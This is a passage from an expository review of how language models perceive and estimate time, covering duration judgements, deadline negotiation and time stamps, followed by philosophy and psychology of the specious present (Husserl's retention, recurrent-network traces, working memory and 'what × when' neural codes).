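| Qwen-2.5-72B | 83.8 | 99.9 | 96.6 | 82.5 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91.3 | 99.9 | 93.5 | 74.0 | 40.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 87.9 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 98.0 | 94.3 |
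| QwQ-32B | 91.5 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.1 |

The last two models are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They nearly always followed the time stamps, whereas the others often chose the longer text even when the time stamps showed it had taken less time.

Wang and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that language models can perceive the passage of time. The models judged finished texts that other systems had written, and could answer correctly by comparing lengths or subtracting times, neither of which requires any sense of how long the texts took to write.

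### Estimating how long their own work takes

Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models to estimate how many seconds they would take to complete each of 68 tasks, such as writing a short program or summarising a text. The tasks actually took them from 1 to 90 seconds.

| Model | Median estimate divided by actual time | Correlation between estimates and actual times |
|---|---|---|
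| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

Garikaparthi's summary describes the estimates as 4 to 7 times too long, but this applies only to the two OpenAI models. The two open models' typical estimates were too short and had no significant relation to the actual times.

Estimates made after the task were no more reliable. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8 seconds. When it used software tools on longer tasks, it estimated 30 seconds for some that had taken 10 minutes.

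The models did well at choosing the slower of two random tasks, but random pairs often differed in duration by a factor of two or more. On 26 pairs chosen to be difficult, they were right between 46% and 58% of the time. GPT-5 got only 2 of 11 pairs right when the task that looked harder was the faster one. Garikaparthi takes this as evidence that GPT-5 relies on apparent difficulty, which is plausible. But if all four models had been guessing, the chance that at least one would do that badly would still be about one in eight.

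A model has access to the text it has already written, so it could in principle work out how many tokens it has produced. But it has no direct information about how fast it generates them. Garikaparthi gives the example of 200 tokens that take 4 seconds on one machine and 20 on another. The text is the same in both cases, so even a perfect token count would not tell the model how much time had passed.

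The OpenAI models' estimates may reflect how long such work takes people, since their training texts contain much more about that. Models can learn how people judge durations. In *The Machine's Internal Clock*, Bao and Srikumar (2026) wrote pairs of short stories based on five known illusions of time. In one pair, a woman spends an evening either doing household tasks or watching a ceiling fan. Both evenings are equally long, but earlier research suggests that the uneventful one should feel longer.

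Sixty people and 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose which event felt longer, either to the character or to themselves as readers. People showed the expected illusion in seven of the ten combinations of illusion and viewpoint, and the models also showed it in all seven of those, usually more strongly. In the illusion about empty evenings, people chose the expected answer 70% of the time from the character's viewpoint, and the models chose it 84% of the time. A model that had learned from many descriptions of boredom would probably do this. Bao and Srikumar describe the models as predicting what would feel longer to a person, and the result is not evidence that an empty evening would feel long to a model.

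### Negotiating against a deadline

A model might not work out the elapsed time even when it could. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a model negotiate a job offer within 4, 5 or 6 minutes. Both conditions gave the time limit at the start, and one also showed the number of seconds left in every message.

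With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time, the negotiators reached a deal in 4% of cases without the countdown and 32% with it. The countdown also raised GPT-4.1's deal rate from 45% to 72%, but made no difference to Qwen3-8B with its reasoning turned off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached almost no deals either way, so its results are little evidence of how it handles time.

GPT-5.1-chat-latest was able to negotiate. When the limit was a number of turns instead of minutes, it reached a deal at least 98% of the time. A model can count turns because they are visible in the conversation.

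But in this experiment, the conversation also contained most of the information about elapsed time. Each message used up time as if spoken at 150 words per minute, and the instructions explained this rule. An average negotiation without the countdown had 627 words, or just over four minutes of speech. The model could have roughly estimated the elapsed time by counting words.

In follow-up tests in May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues instructed models to keep such an estimate. The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal.

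| Model | Time limit at the start only | Instructed to track time | Shown the remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7 | 35.7 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3 | 55.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3 | 14.3 | 35.3 |

The instruction worked very well for one model, fairly well for another and not at all for the third. A reminder to act with urgency, with no numbers in it, also led to more deals than the countdown did, so the instruction's success with GPT-5.1-chat-latest does not show that the model's estimates were accurate. Some of the improvement may have come from reminding the model that the deadline mattered.

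### What time stamps and clocks change

A model that receives the time of each message can treat the newest time stamp as the current time and calculate delays by subtraction. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether models act sensibly on such information. For example, if a model has looked up a share price and the user asks for it again five seconds later, the old answer may still do, but after an hour the model should look it up again. It doesn't need to look up the radius of the Earth again, however long the delay.

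The researchers wrote conversations for 76 situations of this kind, varied the delay before the last question, and asked people whether the model should look the information up again. They kept 3,016 cases in which people clearly agreed. They scored each model by averaging its accuracy on cases that called for a new search with its accuracy on cases that did not. A model that always searched would score 50%, because it would be right in every case that called for a search and wrong in all the others.

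The best of 18 models scored just over 55% without time stamps, and none scored above 65% with them. Time stamps led most models to search more often, even when people thought it unnecessary. The models also searched more in longer conversations, as if they were using the number of turns as a rough measure of time.

Subtraction does not seem to be the main problem, since scores hardly improved when the researchers gave the models the length of the delay directly. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning mentioned a time stamp in fewer than 4% of cases. Detailed instructions with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most of the others. More training on such cases greatly improved the smaller open models the researchers tried it on, so these models could learn to use the information. The models named here date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may score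 higher.

In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) fed the number of elapsed seconds directly into the internal activity of Qwen2.5-3B instead of stating it in the text. A small added component turned the seconds into 31 numbers, which scaled and shifted the activity in the model's layers. The text described a situation, such as stored data that expires after 300 seconds, and the model had to choose the right action. For the same text, the model should use the data after 100 seconds and replace it after 400.

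After training, the model chose correctly in 93% of cases. Without the time signal, accuracy was 55%. When the researchers swapped the signals between cases, accuracy fell to 33%, because the model often chose the action that fit the swapped time. This is good evidence that the model used the signal. However, a similarly trained version that received the time as ordinary text reached 99%. The hidden signal also transferred poorly to a type of problem left out of training, where accuracy was 51%. Siavoshian and colleagues point out that an outside clock supplies the seconds, so the model does not keep time by itself.

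A clock tool, a program that a model can call to get the current time, also supplies readings from outside. Each reading starts to go out of date as soon as it enters the text. If a model calls the clock at 10:00:00 and then writes for two minutes, the latest time in its input is still 10:00:00. But with two readings, the model could measure its own speed. If a second call returns 10:00:40 after the model has written 2,000 tokens, it has been producing about 50 tokens per second, and it can use that rate to estimate how long the next task will take. Garikaparthi's models had no clock and could not do this.

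A model without a clock or a date in its input has to infer today's date from what it learned in training and from any clues in the conversation. The latest events in its training data only establish the earliest possible date. Suppose a model's training data ends in January, the developer releases it in June, and people use it for the following 12 months. If usage is constant over that period, the best single guess for the date of a conversation is in December, 11 months after the data ends. A model that treats the end of its training data as the present would be between 5 and 17 months behind.

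## Is a trace of the past in a network's present state enough for a specious present?

People listening to a tune hear each note follow the one before it, even though the first note is over by the time the second sounds. If listeners are aware only of what is happening at each moment, it is hard to see how they could hear a tune instead of a series of unrelated notes. In a recurrent network or a set of leaky units, the present state depends on what happened earlier, and some philosophers have argued that a trace of this kind explains how people can hear a tune.

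### James, Husserl and the note just gone

William James distinguished the strict present, which has no duration, from the specious present, which lasts long enough for something to change. He described the specious present as a duration "with a bow and a stern" and thought we perceive the whole stretch before we pick out its two ends.

Edmund Husserl, the German philosopher who founded phenomenology (the study of experience as it appears to the person having it), gave a more detailed account in his 1905 lectures. The philosopher Tim van Gelder illustrates it in *Wooden Iron?* with the tune "Yankee Doodle". At the moment "-kee" sounds, a listener's awareness includes a primal impression of "-kee", a retention of "Yan-" and a protention of "Doo-".

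People hear a tune as a tune while it is still playing. Husserl made this point against a view he attributed to Alexius Meinong, on which a listener is aware of each note separately and then takes in the whole tune through a further mental act. That act could happen only after the notes had ended.

In retention, a note that has just ended is still part of the present experience, but it is experienced as just past. This differs from remembering a concert the next day. When "Doo-" sounds, "Yan-" seems further back than "-kee", and retention reaches back only a limited way. Husserl denied that retention is an image or an echo, since an echo of "Yan-" would be a present sound and the listener would hear two notes at once. He called retention a kind of perception, though he admitted that a "perceived past" sounded like "wooden iron", a contradiction in terms.

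Retentions are also nested. In *Civil Schizophrenia*, the philosopher Dan Lloyd (2012) explains that consciousness at 10:10 includes a retention of consciousness at 10:09, which in turn includes a retention of 10:08, and so on. Lloyd uses whole minutes for clarity, but Husserl had a continuous flow in mind.

### What each model would require of a network

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts theories of temporal experience into three main types. They make very different demands on a network.

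On the cinematic model, experience is a rapid series of stills. A network would need only a series of states with static contents, and a feedforward network that receives one frame at a time already has one. But the model makes it hard to explain why we seem to see things move. If you find your neighbour's dustbin in the middle of the road, you infer that it has moved, but when a friend waves goodbye, you seem to see the movement itself. Philippe Chuard, who defends the cinematic model, accepts that we seem to perceive change but denies that we perceive it directly. The encyclopedia counts integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, as cinematic because Tononi and Koch describe the stream of consciousness as a succession of "snapshots" that each cover about 100 milliseconds.

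The philosophers Simon Prosser and Valtteri Arstila have defended a dynamic kind of snapshot. A momentary experience can present a ball in one place and moving right, much as a diagram can show a ball with an arrow. The content concerns a single moment, so no retention is necessary. The waterfall illusion gives this view some support. After people stare at a waterfall, nearby rocks seem to drift upwards without getting any higher, which suggests that the visual system can signal motion without representing a series of positions.

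A network could meet this requirement with a motion detector like the one in the fly's visual system. The detector's output of +1 could mean "left before right", which represents a past event, or just "moving right", which does not. If later stages use the output only to steer, "moving right" is enough to explain everything they do. The detector needs an earlier signal to produce its output, but the output can depend on that signal without representing it.

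Dynamic snapshots are less useful for explaining how people experience a knock followed by a flash, because nothing moves from one to the other. A defender of the snapshot view would probably have to say that people judge the order of such events without perceiving it.

Husserl's retentional model requires a momentary state whose content spans an interval, such as "C, and just before it, B". Grush's series of estimates for past, present and future moments has this form. An input window with a beep in the first slot and a boop in the last has a cruder version of it, provided that later stages treat the slots as standing for different times.

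On the extensional model, an experience of change is spread out in time. If a traffic light turns from red to green, the experience of red comes before the experience of green, and together they take about as long as the events. So no single state of a network could be an experience of succession, but a series of states might be. Even a feedforward network without a window goes through a series of states, however, and defenders of this model agree that a mere succession of experiences is not an experience of succession. Something has to bind the stages together. In a recurrent network each state helps to produce the next, but it is unclear whether that binds them in the right way.

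Suppose we froze a recurrent network just after it processed the second of two notes, C and D. On the retentional model, the frozen state could still have the content "C, then D", whereas on the extensional model, the experience of one note giving way to the other would also need the earlier steps.

### Retention as a position

In the 1990s, van Gelder and the biologist Francisco Varela proposed that retention consists in a system's position in its state space. Van Gelder's example is Lexin, a network that Sven Anderson and Robert Port designed to recognise patterns of sound. Each sound draws the network's state towards a particular point, where it would settle if the sound continued. When another sound begins, the state turns towards a different point. The network recognises a familiar pattern by passing through a region of the state space that it can reach only after that pattern.

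A much simpler system shows the principle. Its state is a point on a graph. The point starts at (0, 0) and moves halfway towards a target at every step. The target is (8, 0) for the note C, (0, 8) for the note D and (0, 0) for silence.

| Input | Positions after each step |
|---|---|
| C, D | (4, 0), (2, 4) |
| D, C | (0, 4), (4, 2) |
| C, silence, D | (4, 0), (2, 0), (1, 4) |

The final position depends on the order of the notes. It also depends on how long ago C sounded, because a silent step between the notes reduces the first number from 2 to 1. A later stage could respond only near (2, 4) and so recognise C followed immediately by D.

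Van Gelder compares this kind of position with seven properties that Husserl ascribed to retention and finds that it matches six of them well. For example, the position is a feature of the present state, and it reflects how long ago an event happened. It reaches back only a limited distance because new inputs gradually erase the effects of old ones. It also involves no image or echo between the system and the past. Van Gelder thinks Husserl was wrong about the seventh property, that retention is a kind of perception, and claimed it because he had no better model.

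Van Gelder also uses Husserl's objection to Meinong against computer models that store a whole sound in a buffer before they analyse it. Such a model can't recognise a tune until the tune has finished, whereas Lexin responds from the first note. This is a fair objection to models that wait for the whole sound, but it doesn't count against stored inputs as such. A network can process a moving input window afresh at every step, and van Gelder concedes that a computational model could work in parallel with the sound.

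It is less clear that the position is *about* the earlier notes. Varela explicitly denied this, saying that "the past acts into the present" but that the system has no representation of it. Van Gelder keeps more of Husserl's language and says that the position "intends" the past, meaning that it is directed at the past. If Varela is right, the theory doesn't satisfy the retentional model, because the state's content doesn't reach beyond the present. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Husserl found it wonderful that the past lives on in the present, so an account that leaves the past out of the content may have explained something else.

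Protention is a bigger problem. Van Gelder identifies it with the same position, considered as the starting point for what the system will do next. But that position determines the system's own future rather than the tune's, and a state can determine what happens next without involving any expectation, as the state of a thrown ball does. A listener who expects "Doo-" can be surprised when the band stops, but a position alone can't be mistaken about what comes next. A network trained to predict the next note is a better candidate, because its prediction can be wrong.

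### Recovering the earlier state

Lloyd thought van Gelder and Varela required too little of a network's present state. For Husserl, what matters is how the past appears now, so it isn't enough for earlier events to have affected the present state. That state has to preserve "the prior Now in all its richness", as the encyclopedia quotes him.

The system on the graph can meet this demand, at least for a while. Since each step goes halfway to the target,

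previous position = 2 × present position − target.

If the present position is (2, 4) and the current note is D, the previous position was (4, 0), which is where C alone would have left it. Repeating this calculation with the target for each earlier sound gives the positions before that. However, each step back doubles any error. An error of 0.01 in the present position grows to about 10 after ten steps, although neither coordinate can exceed 8. Lloyd says that a recurrent network can in principle maintain a pattern indefinitely, but noise soon makes the exact past unrecoverable.

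Lloyd proposed Elman's network as a better model of Husserl's account of the present. Its input units correspond to the primal impression, and its context units, which hold a copy of the last hidden state, correspond to retention. The network computed that hidden state partly from a copy of the one before it, so he finds in the network the nesting that Husserl described.

This raises the opposite worry to van Gelder's. A copy of the last hidden state is a present state that resembles a past one, which is very close to the echo that Husserl rejected. In Elman's network the copy has its own connections, so the hidden units can learn to treat it differently from new input. Whether they treat it as *past* depends on how training has led them to use it.

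Lloyd tested his proposal with a network that received beeps at random times, each followed by a boop after the same short delay. The network easily learned to predict when the boops would come. He then trained a second network, the metanet, to extract information from the first network's hidden units. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, after several million training cycles the metanet could identify the current input, the next output and, less accurately, the hidden layer's entire previous state. Lloyd compared these to primal impression, protention and retention, but he did not claim that the network was conscious.

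The metanet's success with the next output is unsurprising, because the first network's output units already compute it from the same hidden units. The current input also feeds directly into those hidden units. Only the recovery of the previous state bears on Lloyd's stronger demand, and the task may have been too regular to test that demand well. If the hidden units go through nearly the same series of states after every beep, a metanet that recognises the third state can supply the second from what it learned in training, without finding a record of that particular second state in the third.

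A better test would disturb the hidden units at random and check whether the metanet could identify each disturbance one step later. Even then, the result would show only what an outside network can recover. The first network uses its previous state to predict boops, but no part of it has to recover that state.

### Looking for retention in brain scans

Lloyd applied the same idea to people by reanalysing brain scans from four earlier studies, on tasks that included reading words and remembering locations. He reasoned that if consciousness at each moment contains a detailed record of the moments just before, scans taken close together should resemble each other more than scans taken further apart. The scans broadly fit this prediction. An artificial network could also recover information about earlier scans from later ones, particularly about the immediate past. Science News' *Spreading Consciousness*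 (2002) reported his view that at least one crucial aspect of thought involves the entire brain.

Grush objected that the result may be an artefact of how Lloyd processed the data. The scanning method could also produce this pattern. It measures blood oxygen, which rises and falls over many seconds after a burst of neural activity, so successive scans partly record the same activity and can make the brain seem to retain its past when it doesn't. Suppose that neural activity at each moment is unrelated to activity at the moment before, but each scan records the average of the last three moments. Neighbouring scans would share two of their three moments and have a correlation of 0.67. Scans two steps apart would have a correlation of 0.33, and scans further apart would have none.

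Klincewicz (2011), in *Neural correlates of temporality?*, discusses a later study in which Lloyd trained pattern-recognition programs to put brain scans from a series in temporal order. The programs then did quite well at ordering scans from an unrelated study, recorded while people were not doing a task. Lloyd traced the information about order mainly to parts of the default mode network, a group of brain areas that are usually more active when people are not doing a task. He proposed that these parts are the basis of our experience of time passing.

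Success on scans from a different study is better evidence than similarity between neighbouring scans, since the programs must have learned something that generalises. But Klincewicz objects that the programs sorted levels of blood oxygen, not the contents of anybody's experience. Lloyd acknowledged that the brain might encode elapsed time without the person being conscious of it. Klincewicz thinks connecting this brain activity to experience would require evidence from the people scanned, such as reports of what they experienced.

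Klincewicz also doubts that Lloyd found the right areas. If every conscious experience has Husserl's structure, the areas that underlie this structure should be active during all of them, yet the areas Lloyd identified become less active when people concentrate on a task. Lloyd's defenders could reply that people lose track of time when absorbed in something, but Klincewicz answers that time then seems to pass faster, which is still an experience of its passing. He adds that the default mode network is poorly integrated in children under nine, who presumably still hear tunes as tunes. Neither point is decisive, because an area can carry information while its average activity is low, and a poorly integrated network may still perform some of its functions.

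### When does a trace have content?

Grush's most general objection is that if retention were just a system's position in its state space, "every physical system in the universe" would have it. Van Gelder himself likens the path of Lexin's state to a flag that gusts of wind push into shape. A flag's shape at any moment depends on the recent gusts and their order, but no one thinks that a flag retains them in Husserl's sense.

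Van Gelder can reply that he identified retention with the position of a system that is *recognising* something. Lexin's designers built it so that a familiar pattern takes its state to the right region, whereas nothing about a flag depends on recognising a pattern of gusts. This reply excludes flags, but it doesn't yet give Lexin's state any content about the past. When the state enters the recognition region, a later stage might use it only as a signal for "that familiar tune". The order of the notes would then have affected the processing without being represented, as with Efron's listeners, who could tell pairs of sounds apart without knowing which sound came first.

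A trace more plausibly represents the past if the system uses it to respond to the past. Suppose the system on the graph has to produce a third note, with the same gap after D as between C and D. It must then distinguish (2, 4), which means no gap, from (1, 4), which means a gap of one step. If training has shaped a later stage to set the delay from the first number, that number has the function of showing how long ago C sounded. The number can also be wrong. If an experimenter changed the state from (2, 4) to (1, 4), the system should wait one step too long.

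The later stage must also treat C's trace as a sign that the note has ended. If it responded to the trace as it would to a faint C sounding now, the system would represent a chord.

These conditions still seem too weak for a specious present. A kitchen timer meets most of them. Its dial has the function of showing how much time has passed since someone set it, other parts use the dial's position to ring the bell, and it can run slow. Explaining how a state can be about the recent past is therefore the easier part of the problem, and we can answer Grush's objection about function without addressing experience.

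### From vehicles to experience

Grush also criticised van Gelder, Varela and Lloyd for drawing conclusions about experience from facts about representational vehicles. A brain state can carry traces of the previous moment even if the experience it produces does not. Anyone who thinks otherwise needs to explain how the experience gets this property from the brain state.

Lloyd could reply to Grush with a separate argument from *Consciousness and Its Discontents*, that what a brain state represents depends on its causes but what a person experiences does not. If a scientist kept a brain in a vat and fed it artificial signals, its states would have different causes from yours, but its experience could be the same. On this view, Grush is wrong to expect an experience to get its content in the way a representation does.

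The reply would make the metanet result much less relevant. That result shows that hidden units carry information about the network's actual past, which is a fact about what caused their activity. If experience doesn't depend on causes, Lloyd would need another way to determine which features of a state matter to experience.

Defenders of the extensional model can reply more directly that time is a special case. An experience of a red square is neither red nor square, but an experience of a sound followed by a flash has parts that come one after another. Ian Phillips concludes that temporal properties are the only ones that experience plainly shares with its objects. Piper builds on this in *The ROM Theory of the Specious Present* (2020) to argue that the timing of brain processes explains the timing we experience because the two resemble each other. On this view, the order of events in experience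 comes from the order of the neural processes that produce it, a relation that Geoffrey Lee calls topological mirroring.

The obvious counterexample is apparent motion, in which people shown two flashes in different places see a single spot move between them, even though the brain could not have worked out the intermediate positions until after the second flash. Piper argues that forward and feedback signals in the visual system take different amounts of time, and that these delays put the relevant processes in the same order as the experience. If so, apparent motion doesn't refute the view. But the argument depends on knowing which brain processes produce the experience, and it is too easy to choose the ones that happen to be in the right order.

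Running an artificial network on a computer ten times slower stretches every interval between its states tenfold but leaves their order unchanged. If experience had to resemble the physical process in duration, the slower run would differ in what it could experience, even though every calculation was the same. There would be no such difference if experience had to resemble the process only in order.

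### Would an explicit model of an interval settle the matter?

Grush's own proposal avoids many of these difficulties. In it, the brain represents a short stretch of time in detail instead of keeping a mere trace, so the content clearly extends beyond the present moment. Barry Dainton, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of these theories, argues that even such a detailed representation would not show that the retentional model is true.

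Suppose neuroscientists found that each momentary brain state contains a complete model of the last few hundred milliseconds, and that this model guides behaviour. A defender of the extensional model could accept this and still maintain that each momentary phase of experience contains only a moment. The experience of movement would come from the way these phases join up over time, and the person would use the brain's model of the interval without experiencing it as a whole. Even philosophers who accept a significant link between computation and experience can deny that all information processing comes with experience, so Dainton's argument doesn't depend on rejecting the link altogether, as John Searle and some others do.

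The same gap exists for the opposing view. Finding that a brain or a network always takes half a second of continuous activity to process a movement would not show that the experience of the movement lasts half a second, because the activity might just prepare for an experience that arises only at the end.

Philosophers disagree about what evidence could settle whether a trace is enough. Lee thinks that facts about how the brain processes temporal information matter most. Dainton relies mainly on careful attention to experience, and thinks that where it conflicts with accepted science, the science may need revision. Kon and Miller propose starting with the philosophical models and modifying them in light of experiments.

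A theory of consciousness could in principle specify which neural processes produce an experience of succession, but most of the leading theories don't. According to a review by Kent and Wittmann that the encyclopedia describes, they mainly concern processes shorter than 300 milliseconds, which might explain why two things seem simultaneous. Processes lasting from about 300 milliseconds to 3 seconds are more plausible candidates for the experience of change. Of the eight theories that Northoff and Lamme compared, only recurrent processing theory and Northoff's temporospatial theory address these longer processes. According to both, experienced succession depends on brain rhythms that continue over a significant stretch of time.

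## What do short-term and working memory contribute to the specious present?

Someone listening to a tune can usually hum back the last few notes, so the brain must store them after they end. Psychologists have measured several kinds of memory that last from a fraction of a second to about half a minute, a range that covers most estimates of how long the specious present lasts. One of these kinds of memory might make a stretch of time seem present, or at least supply its contents.

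### Sensory, short-term and working memory

Sensory memory is a large but very brief record of what has just reached the senses. George Sperling demonstrated it in 1960 by showing people three rows of four letters for 50 milliseconds. When he asked for all 12 letters, people could name only four or five. In other trials, he played a high, middle or low tone just after the letters vanished to indicate which row to name, and people got about three of its four letters right. They didn't know which row they would have to name until the tone sounded, so about nine of the 12 letters must still have been available then. When the tone came a second later, most of this advantage was gone.

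Short-term memory holds less but lasts longer. People can usually repeat about seven digits in order, partly by grouping them and silently rehearsing them. If they have to do another task, such as counting backwards, they forget most of what they were holding within about 20 seconds.

Working memory is the small amount of information that a person keeps ready for a current task, such as the digit to carry in a sum. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, give its usual capacity as three or four items. Many psychologists now think of it as a limited resource divided among items, so each extra item makes memory of the others less precise.

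A working memory capacity measured in items does not correspond to a fixed length of time. Four notes that start 150 milliseconds apart span 450 milliseconds from the first to the last, while four notes that start two seconds apart span six seconds. If working memory alone set the limits of the specious present, slowing the notes by this much would make the present more than ten times as long.

### What the estimates measured

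Estimates of the specious present's length come from different kinds of evidence. White and Grush based theirs on models of perception. The psychologist Ernst Pöppel looked at how people divide up speech, movement and ambiguous pictures. Wilhelm Wundt and his student Dietze played people series of beats, in experiments that William James described in 1890.

| Length | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
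| At most 100 milliseconds | White | How long a finished perception keeps its "present" marker without an update |
| About 200 milliseconds | Grush | How far the brain's estimates reach into the past and the future, taken together |
| About 3 seconds | Pöppel | How long the units last into which people tend to group what they say, do and see |
| 3.6 to 6 seconds | Wundt | The longest series of beats that people could take in as one cluster |
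| 12 seconds | Dietze | The longest series of beats that people could recognise when they heard it again |

Dietze's result is a measure of memory. People could recognise a series of 40 beats, 0.3 seconds apart (12 seconds in total), but only if they grouped the beats into fives or eights. When they grouped them only in pairs, the limit was 16 beats, or 4.8 seconds at the same speed. A better way of grouping beats is unlikely to make another seven seconds seem present.

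James said the specious present lasts from a few seconds to probably no more than a minute. In another Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, the philosopher Robin Le Poidevin suspects that such a wide range reflects more than one definition. James may sometimes have meant the span of short-term memory and sometimes the interval that people perceive as both present and extended in time.

The shortest estimates have the opposite problem. Neither White's store nor Grush's series lasts long enough to contain two notes 300 milliseconds apart, yet people easily hear such notes as part of one tune. White and Grush may be right about the processes they describe, but those processes may be too brief to explain how people hear a tune.

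### A functional proposal

Another proposal defines the specious present by its function, as the recent information that a system holds together, in order, and ready to guide action and report. When a boop follows a beep, for example, the listener can say which came first, tap out the rhythm or prepare for a third sound without searching for the beep. This definition could apply to a brain or an artificial network, and it doesn't require the states that represent the two sounds to occur in the same order as the sounds.

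However, remembering a note is different from hearing it. Suppose a choir director gives the singers their starting note ten seconds before they come in. During the wait, a singer keeps the note in mind, knows that it came before the director raised a hand, and could hum it on request. The note meets every condition in the proposal, but the singer no longer seems to be hearing it. Husserl distinguished retention from recollection for much the same reason.

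A defender could add that the information must come straight from perception, without any effort to keep it or bring it back. That excludes the singer's note, but the defender would also be giving up the idea that working memory *is* the specious present, although the two could still share some contents.

Le Poidevin raises a related objection, that we can hold something in short-term memory and still recognise it as past. By the time someone hears the last digit of a phone number, the first seems to be over. One reply is that the first note of a tune also seems to be over when the second sounds, and the proposal claims only that the listener is aware of the whole stretch at once. But someone holding a phone number in memory is also aware of all its digits at once, so this awareness can't be what distinguishes hearing a tune from remembering a number.

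Sensory memory poses a different problem because its traces can persist without any temporal order. If someone waves a sparkler at two metres per second and each point of light stays visible for 100 milliseconds, viewers see a 20-centimetre streak, with many of the sparkler's past positions side by side. Sperling's letters also had no temporal order, since they all appeared together. The functional proposal handles both cases well because it requires order. Unlike the singer's note, sensory memory is vivid and tied to the senses, but it doesn't supply a succession by itself.

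### Levels of integration

The psychologist Marc Wittmann distinguishes three levels at which the brain combines events over time. A functional moment lasts some tens of milliseconds, and people often can't tell the order of events within it. An experienced moment lasts up to about three seconds, long enough for notes to form a phrase or beats to form a rhythm. Mental presence lasts longer and depends on working memory, which lets people keep track of what they are doing. In this scheme, the last few notes of a tune belong to an experienced moment, and the singer's starting note belongs to mental presence.

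The scheme also explains why the estimates disagree, since White was describing something close to a functional moment and Dietze something close to mental presence. But it doesn't explain why the middle level feels different from the longest one. A note from two seconds ago and one from ten seconds ago might be held in different kinds of memory, or in the same memory but with different ages.

Kent and Wittmann found that most theories of consciousness leave out the processes of the experienced moment. Global workspace theory, which Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop, is a good test of this criticism. It holds that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many otherwise separate processes. According to Dehaene and Naccache, this happens suddenly, about 250 milliseconds after a stimulus, and the workspace is limited to one representation at a time. This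 describes how people become conscious of a single note. To explain how they hear C followed by D, the theory would have to allow "C, then D" to be a single representation, or include another kind of memory that supplies the C.

The theory is relevant to longer periods, though, because Dehaene and Naccache think that keeping information active across a delay requires conscious access. They cite experiments on conditioning, in which people or animals learn that one stimulus predicts another. This learning can happen without awareness if the two stimuli overlap, but depends on awareness if they are separated by a gap of one or two seconds. That gap is well within Wittmann's experienced moment. The result connects consciousness with holding information across the gap, but it doesn't show that the two stimuli seem to belong to one present.

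### Units for what and when

The functional proposal requires a memory that preserves the order of events, which some forms of storage do not. For example, neurons that store a beep by firing steadily do not record how long ago it occurred.

Adding a separate group of units for elapsed time doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a beep sounded 300 milliseconds ago and a boop is sounding now. The active units are "beep", "boop", "now" and "300 milliseconds ago". If the sounds were swapped, the same four units would be active, so a later stage could not recover their order.

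A network can avoid this by tuning each unit to both an item and a delay. The first sequence then activates "beep 300 milliseconds ago" and "boop now", while the reverse sequence activates two other units. Sarkar, Zuo and colleagues, mainly at Boston University, developed a model of this kind in *"What" × "When" working memory representations using Laplace Neural Manifolds* (2024). They start from the idea that a memory's content should stay the same as the memory recedes into the past. People can judge separately whether something happened and when it happened, which suggests that the brain can read out each independently.

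In the model, the activity of each unit is a product:

mᵢⱼ(x, t) = gᵢ(x) hⱼ(t),

where gᵢ(x) is how strongly the unit responds to item x, and hⱼ(t) is how strongly it responds to something that happened t seconds ago. Suppose a unit has a g of 1 for beeps and 0.2 for boops, and an h of 1 at 300 milliseconds and 0.3 at 600. Its activity is 1 for a beep 300 milliseconds ago and 0.3 for a beep 600 milliseconds ago. For a boop, the values are 0.2 and 0.06. The response to a beep is five times the response to a boop at both delays. A later stage can therefore use the same weights to identify the sound however old it is, although noise will cause more errors as the activity gets weaker.

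This code needs many units. Covering 20 sounds at 10 delays, with one unit for each combination, takes 200. In a simple recurrent network, the connections that move activity from one delay to the next must also follow the same pattern for every item. Sarkar and colleagues call this a very strong constraint, which most network models of the brain do not satisfy. But researchers have found neurons tuned to combinations of stimulus and time in several brain regions, so the brain may use this code despite these requirements.

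The model uses logarithmically spaced delays and comes in two versions, one with the gradually decaying units of the Laplace account and one with the briefly active units that resemble time cells. Both versions record the same item and the same delay, but they look different when a standard method is used to summarise the activity of many neurons. The decaying units seem to hold the item in a stable pattern, while the pattern in the briefly active units seems to rotate. A neuroscientist who looked only at these summaries could conclude that one brain area stores an item by firing steadily and another does not, even though both carry the same information.

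Sarkar and colleagues compared how many independent patterns of activity neurons go through in the model and in the monkey recordings that Cueva and colleagues analysed. In the model, each doubling of the recording time adds about the same number of patterns, because the delays are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The number also rose more and more slowly in the recordings. This fits the model but is fairly weak evidence for it, since a network that gradually settles towards a fixed point would also go through fewer new patterns over time.

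The detailed circuit that Sarkar and colleagues propose remembers only one item, such as the direction of a light. Holding every possible combination of features would require wiring that they describe as daunting. The code could in principle represent a tune, with one active group of units for each recent note, but nobody has shown that this circuit can keep several notes separate.

They also point out that time alone has little effect on performance in working-memory tasks. If so, the experienced moment can't simply end when working memory fails. An item could stay easy to identify while its age became less and less clear, and the experienced moment might last only as long as the order of events remains clear. Working memory would then contribute to the specious present without making everything it holds seem present.

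### Timing and memory in one window

If the same memory holds items and their ages, judging time and remembering things should interfere with each other, and they do. When people have to remember more items, they tend to underestimate how long the task is taking. When they prioritize timing, they do worse at other tasks, including working-memory tasks.

Psychologists distinguish prospective timing, in which people know in advance that they will judge a duration, from retrospective timing, in which they find out only afterwards. A 2010 meta-analysis by Block and colleagues found that a demanding task makes prospective estimates shorter and retrospective estimates longer. Many researchers took this as evidence for two processes, an internal clock that depends on attention and a later reconstruction from memory.

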